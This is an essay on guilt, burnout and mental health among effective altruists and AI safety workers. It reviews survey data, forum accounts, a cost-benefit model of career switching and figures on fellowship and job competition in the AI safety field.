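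The best-documented case of someone who read "Replacing Guilt" and still had a breakdown is an engineer who wrote on the EA Forum about the danger of aiming for the minimum of self-care. After reading it, the engineer accepted that constant misery couldn't last, but then tried to work out how little leisure would be enough. They logged every half-hour in a spreadsheet and cancelled plans with friends unless they could work together. In 2018, the engineer coordinated volunteers for an EA conference and ran biosecurity events on top of a full-time job, yet felt "basically worthless". The breakdown came in the middle of that year and nearly put the engineer in hospital. The engineer then spent a month under family supervision.

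The engineer later explained why the plan fails even by its own standard. Someone who gets by on seven hours of sleep has learned only that the minimum is seven or less, so they try six and a half. A therapist compared this to anorexic patients who reach a target weight and then lower it. Living close to the minimum also leaves no slack for a bereavement or, in the engineer's case, a change of medication. Choosing the right project can also matter a hundred times more than working extra hours.

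The engineer says that more than one pattern of thought caused the breakdown, so the account can't show that altruistic guilt alone would have caused it. It does show that someone can agree with Soares about exhaustion and still treat rest as something to minimise. Soares's claim that effort is only worth what it achieves may even encourage this, if a reader judges every hour of leisure the same way.

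One commenter argued that very productive people generally work extremely hard, citing FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, who reportedly never took holidays. The commenter later came to think that something like a nine-to-five approach is probably best for long-term impact.

Another account describes something close to scrupulosity. In 80,000 Hours' *Guilt, imposter syndrome & doing good*, a compilation of interviews with 16 podcast guests, the organisation's former chief executive discusses self-doubt and a chronic sense of falling short. The engineer's post quotes the same interview in a passage about constantly checking whether each desire is a little unethical and not feeling entitled to money earned from a job.

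### Surveys of the wider movement

Such stories can't show how common the problem is. Sleegers and Moss (2023), in *EA Survey 2022*, asked people across the movement whether EA ideas and the EA community had improved or worsened their mental health. 36.8 percent said it had improved, 36.0 percent said it had stayed about the same, 13.6 percent said it had got somewhat worse and 2.8 percent said it had got much worse. Highly engaged respondents were more likely to report a change in either direction. When a reader asked for a baseline, Moss replied that it wasn't clear which other group would make a fair comparison.

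People whom EA had harmed badly may have left before they could answer the survey. A member of the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement, pointed out that if many people had left for this reason, those who had stayed longest should report the best effects. Newer members instead reported slightly larger improvements. This is some evidence that people leaving after a few years didn't skew the results, but it doesn't account for those who leave before their first survey.

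In the 2020 wave, about 540 respondents wrote down what they disliked about EA, and Moss later reread the answers about high standards. Three quarters of those answers weren't about how EA members seem to regard other people. Many respondents said they didn't think anyone looked down on them but still felt bad, because of how much EA seemed to ask or because everyone else was so talented. These answers are the closest any of the surveys comes to describing the moral pressure discussed here, but Moss didn't report how many people felt it.

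Surveys devoted to mental health find more problems, largely because of who answers them. *EA Mental Health Survey Results and Analysis* covers 303 people who responded in 2018. Of these, 45 percent had been diagnosed with at least one mental disorder, compared with national rates of no more than about 25 percent. The analyst could not tell whether EA or the survey itself had attracted people with disorders. In most of the statistical models, people more involved in EA had slightly better mental health, but the association was never statistically significant.

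*2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* describes a survey aimed at people who were already struggling. Of the 322 respondents who named problems they wanted support with, 65.8 percent named anxiety, 60.2 percent depression and 49.1 percent burnout. Jennings, Grossmann and Farkas (2023), in *2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results*, found an average life satisfaction of 6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.3 in the European Union in 2018. They warned that their figures apply only to people interested in mental health and productivity, because they had advertised the survey heavily in those circles.

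Rethink Priorities' *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* used newer answers, from December 2023 and January 2024, but it was about satisfaction with the community. Rethink Wellbeing, which runs peer-support courses, closed another mental health survey in March 2026 and planned to publish the results in April or May.

### Distress among people working on AI safety

For the podcast interview, Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and similar causes. According to the 80,000 Hours transcript, between 60 and 110 people answered each question, most of them aged 25 to 45. The median person chose six psychological difficulties from a list. Guilt affected 56 percent and burnout 59 percent, and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving because of such difficulties. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

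The share of people who report guilt depends heavily on how a survey asks about it. The 2021 survey didn't list guilt as an option, and at most 2.2 percent of respondents wrote it in. The two surveys also asked different things, since a person can feel guilty without wanting support for it. The 56 percent figure is therefore reasonable evidence that guilt is familiar to people in this work, but a poor estimate of how many it seriously harms.

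In August 2026, someone working in AI safety used Greenberg's figures in a forum post calling for more mental health support in the field. The writer included an AI model's estimate that the field was losing 6 to 7 percent of its total output, but had only skimmed the reasoning, so the number deserves little weight. One commenter added that believing the stakes are enormous makes people anxious, but also makes them change careers and work hard. It may therefore be hard to reduce the anxiety without losing some of the effort.

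Another commenter doubted that AI safety was unusually harmful and compared Greenberg's results with studies of early-career academics, which the commenter had found with a chatbot's help.

| Difficulty | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---:|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of PhD students had frequent imposter thoughts |
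| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 24% of doctoral researchers were severely lonely, during the pandemic |
| Considered cutting back or leaving | 45% | 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving over mental health |

The commenter suspected that people in AI safety find it flattering to blame their distress on the importance of the work, when long hours and competition for status might explain much of it. A critic replied that academia is notorious for low pay and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. Similar rates of distress in the two fields would then suggest that something else, perhaps the subject itself, is making people in AI safety unhappy. The commenter answered that many newcomers to AI safety move between short fellowships and grants,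 much like young academics.

That answer weakens the critic's inference, but it doesn't show how much thinking about catastrophe adds to the burden. The comparison is also rough, because the questions differ and many of Greenberg's respondents are outside AI. Still, it shows that high percentages alone are not evidence that the subject imposes a special burden.

None of these surveys isolates the effect of being urged to change career. Someone who reports guilt may be reacting to an adviser, or may have worried about the world's problems long before hearing of EA. To tell these apart, researchers would have to follow people from before they were first urged to switch, including those who declined or left, and compare them with similar people who were never urged.

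The personal account *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) suggests how the pressure might work. It describes a summer at Constellation, a shared AI safety workplace in the San Francisco Bay Area. One newcomer arrived well connected and fairly sure of making a major life change, but quickly burned out and moved back towards a conventional path. Workload alone didn't seem to explain this, since colleagues and housemates kept talking about AI after work. A senior programme manager suggested that people find it hard to stop when the stakes are always another reason to continue. The author, who also recruits students to the field, writes that career decisions there can become a "referendum on whether you're doing enough with your life". They are unsure how common such problems are, but argue that people who encourage others to leave careers and move cities take on some responsibility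 for what happens to them afterwards.

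## Personal fit and the odds of a successful switch

Someone on the EA Forum asked whether they should force themselves to work on AGI alignment (making AGI pursue the goals its makers intend). They were also interested in starting a company, and wondered whether alignment was so much more important that they should do a PhD in machine learning instead of work they liked and expected to be good at.

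One person asked someone who expected to have to force themselves into alignment research why they expected that, and whether they had tried any. The person asking had studied public policy and used to think they were the wrong sort of person for technical work. After starting an introductory course and writing up ideas for an open research problem, they were surprised to find that they weren't a terrible fit. Another person advised against both following a passion and forcing yourself into whatever job looks best on paper. They recommended trying several areas through courses, internships and summer jobs, and thought it fine to be unsure until your late twenties or later.

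Some tests of fit take very little effort. The forum user deco, a software engineer with twelve months to change career, learned a good deal just by working through an application for a three-month research programme. Deco found the prospect of reading and writing papers unexciting and decided that engineering for AI safety would be a better match.

A test like this shows what someone enjoys, but not whether anyone will hire them. Mid-career people may have to give up months of pay to find that out. In a 2025 post on the forum, Dan MacKinlay modeled when that risk is worth taking.

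### One applicant's gamble

MacKinlay's example is Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about a tenth of her income to charity. She has saved enough to spend six months looking for a job in AI safety. Searching costs her *c* a year, mostly in lost pay. She applies for *r* jobs a year, each with the same chance *p* of an offer. A new job would be worth *S* a year more to her than her old one, counting her pay, her donations and the good she does at work, all measured in dollars. She discounts the future at a yearly rate *d*, so gaining *S* every year from now on is worth *S*/*d* today.

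Offers arrive at an average rate of *rp* a year, so searching gains her *rpS*/*d* a year and costs her *c*. If she is willing to search for up to *L* years, the expected value of trying is

[(1 − *e*<sup>−(*d* + *rp*)*L*</sup>) / (*d* + *rp*)] × (*rpS*/*d* − *c*).

The first factor is the expected length of the search, with later months discounted, and is always positive. The attempt is therefore worth making if the second factor is positive, which happens when *p* is above

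*p*\* = *cd* / (*rS*).

Having more savings makes a good gamble better and a bad one worse, but doesn't change the break-even chance.

Suppose, using invented figures, that searching costs $100,000 a year, the discount rate is 0.3, and the applicant makes 20 applications a year for jobs worth an extra $60,000 a year. Each application then costs $5,000 and getting a job is worth $200,000, so the applicant breaks even if each application has a 2.5 percent chance of success. Someone with exactly these odds who searches for six months has about a 78 percent chance of not getting a job.

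So advisers can sincerely recommend a gamble that usually fails, and a sensible person can accept it. But the result depends heavily on *S*, which includes how much applicants value doing good through their own work. Someone who overestimates how useful they would be will calculate a break-even chance that is too low.

The break-even chance is higher if forecasts leave only a few years that matter. MacKinlay suggests setting the discount rate at roughly one divided by that number of years. If only the next year matters, the rate is 1 and the break-even chance in the illustration rises to 8.3 percent, which means a 57 percent chance of an offer within six months. The job could also do more good in that year than in an ordinary one, which would lower the break-even chance.

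The model also treats applications as independent, but a person who doesn't suit one employer probably doesn't suit the next. Suppose a quarter of applicants have a 10 percent chance with each application and the rest have none. The average chance per application is still 2.5 percent, but only about 16 percent of applicants would get an offer in six months, compared with 22 percent in the model. In that case, applicants should also learn from early rejections and stop sooner than they had planned.

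The formula also assumes that people who fail go straight back to their old job, which MacKinlay calls optimistic. In the illustration, six months of searching costs $50,000. Returning to a job that permanently pays $20,000 a year less would cost another $67,000 at the same discount rate. The formula leaves out this cost, which could easily be the largest for people whose old career is hard to rejoin.

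### When more applicants help

MacKinlay then asks how many applicants like Alice would be best for the field. Her lost pay matters to her, but the field loses only the good she would otherwise have done, which is mainly her $18,000 a year in donations. MacKinlay assumes that the number of jobs is fixed and that employers know exactly how good each applicant is and hire the best. An extra applicant therefore helps only if she is better than someone who would otherwise have been hired.

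How often that happens depends on how much people differ. MacKinlay first tries an exponential distribution, in which some applicants are several times better than average but almost nobody is twenty times better. With *n* posts, *K* applicants and an average impact of *m*, one more applicant adds *nm*/(*K* + 1) a year. If there are 100 posts and the average applicant would do $50,000 of good a year, the next applicant adds about $5,000 a year when 1,000 people have applied, and about $500 when 10,000 have. Once enough people have applied, the lost donations outweigh the gain from another applicant, and further recruitment does harm.

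If a few people are instead worth hundreds of others, the benefit of another applicant shrinks much more slowly, because the next one might be exceptional. In one such distribution, a tenfold increase in applicants reduces the value of the next one to about a third, compared with a tenth under the exponential distribution. The field could then benefit from more people trying to switch, even if a very large number of them fail.

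MacKinlay also argues that applicants will keep coming long after the field has enough. In one version with a few exceptional people, the best number of applicants is about 11,600, but people find it worth applying until there are more than 178,000. MacKinlay's explanation is that one more application costs Alice the equivalent of $690, while the field loses $18,000. But the $690 is for a single application, and the $18,000 is for a whole year without donations. A failed six-month attempt costs Alice $25,000 and charities about $9,000, so she bears more of the loss than they do. The gap may be real for other reasons, but these figures don't establish it.

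Nobody has measured how much applicants to AI safety jobs differ. The best data on selection come from MATS (2026), a fellowship that pairs people with research mentors. In three cohorts, application materials explained only 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did afterwards. Mentors rated only the people admitted, so applications may still be good at identifying the weakest candidates. But employers don't know exactly how good each applicant is, and if they often pick the wrong people, a larger applicant pool helps less than the model implies.

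MATS also found that average mentor ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, although the number of applicants varied a good deal. This gives little support to the idea that more applicants bring better fellows, but it doesn't rule the idea out, because a ten-point scale can't show that someone is a hundred times better than average.

Some people in the field think that wide recruitment does little harm. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that if outreach attracts weak candidates, funders and later programmes such as MATS can keep their standards high. That would protect the quality of the research, but rejected applicants would still lose the time they had spent, which is what worries MacKinlay.

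### What a hire adds

Even a successful applicant may add little. Suppose Alice would do $100,000 of good a year in a new job and the runner-up would have done $90,000. Her counterfactual impact is $10,000 a year, so if she also stops giving $18,000 a year, the world is $8,000 a year worse off than if she hadn't switched. Pausing donations during the search adds to the loss, whether or not she gets an offer.

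Under the exponential distribution, an applicant who gets a job adds, on average, exactly what the average applicant would accomplish in it. This holds no matter how many people apply, because a larger pool raises the expected performance of the person hired and the person displaced by the same amount. Alice would lose $78,000 a year in pay and donations by switching, and MacKinlay finds that this outweighs her expected contribution. If a few people are far better than everyone else, getting a job over many other applicants is evidence of being one of them, and the expected contribution grows with the number of applicants. MacKinlay concludes that someone like Alice should donate unless she has strong evidence both that such people exist and that she is probably one of them.

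This is a useful warning, but the recommendation is stronger than the model can support. Most of the $78,000 is Alice's own pay. She has good reason to care about that, but it isn't a loss to anyone she is trying to help. If only the effect on them counts, the job just has to do more good than her $18,000 in donations. The model also leaves out what the runner-up does next. If they take another useful job in AI safety, Alice has added more than the difference between them.

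Converting everything to dollars also hides the difficulty of comparing different causes. One commenter noticed this because they gave only to animal charities but thought they might be better suited to working on AI safety. MacKinlay agreed that such a trade is hard to price and doubted that the values at stake are fully comparable. The model also can't show whether AI safety is shorter of money or of people.

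MacKinlay limits the conclusion in other ways. People early in their careers have less to lose, and founders create jobs instead of competing for them. Someone at a technology company might do a lot of good by persuading their current employer to take AI safety seriously. MacKinlay advises everyone else to apply for a few jobs before resigning, to seek a grant to pay for the transition, and to treat a major funder's refusal as a reason to stay in their current job.

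### Posts, places and applicants

According to MacKinlay, the success rates the model requires were not available. Existing figures suggest that the average applicant's chances are poor.

A 2026 forum comment cites about 1,100 full-time staff at self-identified AI safety organisations, a figure from a 2025 forum analysis. The analysis listed 620 people at 68 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 non-technical ones, compared with a total of about 400 in 2022. The analyst found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, and estimated staff numbers from their websites. Readers found errors in both directions. A researcher at one Berkeley centre counted about 18 technical staff where the list had 10, while someone at a Cambridge institute thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the relevant questions. The list also leaves out people who work on safety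 at organisations that don't describe themselves as AI safety organisations.

Those are existing staff, not vacancies. The analyst estimated that technical staff had grown by 21 percent a year, which would mean about 130 additional people in the following year, plus replacements for those who leave. According to the same comment, people who run talent programmes projected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, and about 300 places in other fellowships. Many fellowships are short or part-time and one person can hold several in turn, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, far more people seem to pass through fellowships each year than these organisations add to their staff.

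Getting a fellowship is also hard. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, up from 878 three cohorts earlier. About 600 people reached the final stage, and about 120, or roughly one applicant in eighteen, received offers. The forum comment puts the acceptance rate at about 15 percent around 2024. The programme has grown much more slowly than the number of applications, from 98 fellows in MATS's *Summer 2025* to a planned 120 in MATS's *Summer 2026*. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) took a record 74 people into its three-month fellowships in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

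The evidence on jobs is thinner. A commenter on *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* described organisations getting 300 to 500 applicants per position, but gave no source. If that is typical, the average applicant has a 0.2 to 0.3 percent chance per application, about a tenth of the break-even chance in the illustration above. A strong candidate could have ten times the average chance, but few people can know in advance that they are a strong candidate.

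Most people who get a fellowship stay in the field, though not necessarily in permanent jobs. MATS reports that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. The forum comment describes 18 fellows five months after an extension of the programme. A third were doing independent research, 22 percent were in doctoral programmes, about 17 percent were at established organisations and 17 percent were unemployed. Among 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 21.5 percent had done another fellowship at some point.

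Part of the difficulty lies in what employers want. In interviews at the end of 2025, hiring managers and funders described organisations that could take only senior people able to work almost unsupervised. Kairos, which runs training programmes, argued in April 2026 that the field's biggest shortage was no longer researchers but generalists, such as programme managers, operations staff and founders. This somewhat supports Campos's view that the field can use many kinds of people, but employers may not recognise them. In a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, someone with more than twenty years in public health recalled hearing from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI work.

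One late-career switcher looked at 73 openings in the first four months of 2025, applied for 27, spent 27 hours on paid work tests and had eight interviews with five organisations (*From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*). The switcher kept going through 50 rejections and treated each application as a way to test fit. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes a more discouraging search, with about seven months of applications for jobs and fellowships from March 2025, and concludes that people at entry level had almost no chance of getting entry-level posts.

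### Encouraging people and turning them away

When a field invites many people to try and accepts few, many will hear that they aren't good enough. A student about to drop out of Stanford to work on alignment objected to this message in *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, a LessWrong post from November 2022. Another post had recommended different work to people depending on how good they were at alignment research. The student thought that nobody could judge this reliably after a year, because people improve, and suspected that constant hints about fixed ability were a large cause of burnout.

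A former alignment researcher disagreed in the comments. They had not met the bar and wished they had given up sooner. They wrote that it might have helped if advice for newcomers had said outright that people below a certain level shouldn't try, though they weren't sure they would have believed it. They were now happy in a relaxed, well-paid machine-learning job, and worried that pushing too many people into AI safety would make others suffer as they had. They also wanted guidance written purely for the applicant's benefit, like ordinary advice on getting into a university, because everything they had found was also written to serve the cause.

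Another commenter sympathised but still preferred that more people try and fail. They had often misjudged people's ability, in both directions, and thought the best way to find out whether someone can do something is to watch them try. A senior figure told this commenter at a 2015 workshop that they were probably not smart enough for alignment. The commenter had by then been studying mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months. Others encouraged them to continue, and two years later the senior figure admitted the mistake. The commenter added that they hadn't yet done much impressive alignment research.

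Both stories can be true, and neither shows which mistake is more common. People who were told they weren't good enough, believed it and left are unlikely to be commenting on LessWrong. Trying can also take a long time. One commenter had heard from researchers that it is hard to judge someone's output on less than six months of work, and that one to two years is more realistic. A programmer may be able to learn quickly from a work test that they aren't suited to the job, but someone attempting original research probably can't find out that fast.

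Encouragement and harsh selection can also come from the same belief. One commenter argued that looking for exceptional people makes sense if they produce most of the value and the field can't train others to match them. This is MacKinlay's second distribution, under which the field benefits from attracting many candidates and rejecting nearly all of them. That policy may be right for the field, but the people it attracts deserve to know about it.

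The most useful distinction in the discussion was about motive. One commenter was not very worried about people who are excited by alignment but don't yet seem good at it, because they may improve and will enjoy the work meanwhile. The commenter worried more about people who feel no excitement but keep going out of a vague sense of obligation. Someone else replied that the obligation isn't vague to these people. They believe that nothing else matters if the world ends, so they can't stop, but they also believe that they aren't good enough to help. Rejection doesn't relieve them, because they still feel obliged to help even when they no longer have the chance.

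People can be enthusiastic about work they are bad at, as a hospital doctor might be about AI policy. But enthusiasm makes a failed attempt less of a loss, because the person spent the time on something they wanted to do. Someone acting only from obligation has to count a failed attempt as a total loss, so it is more important for them to run a small test first, such as a month of part-time study, which the commenter who worried about them thought perfectly reasonable.

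A machine-learning specialist urged the Stanford student to get a second opinion from relatives or the university's support services before doing anything drastic. The specialist warned that wanting a sudden career change can be a sign of burnout, depression or a wish to escape some other situation. The student replied that they had made the decision offline long before. The advice still seems right for most people, especially when the step is hard to reverse, because a friend with no stake in AI safety is better placed to notice that someone is exhausted.

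*Stop Applying And Get To Work*, written after seven months of applications, recommends that people with short timelines, enough savings and the ability to motivate themselves stop applying and start doing the work. This avoids competition for a fixed number of jobs, but it also means no employer judges whether the work is any good, so a person could spend a year of savings on research that nobody needs.

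Better feedback would help people on either course. MacKinlay wants employers to publish how many people apply, reach interview and get offers at each level of seniority, and to tell applicants roughly where they ranked. One training organisation already tries to word its decision emails so that people who would do better elsewhere consider other options, and promising candidates don't read too much into one rejection. The 200th-best of 2,210 applicants should draw a very different conclusion from a rejection than the 2,000th, but at present neither may be able to tell where they ranked.
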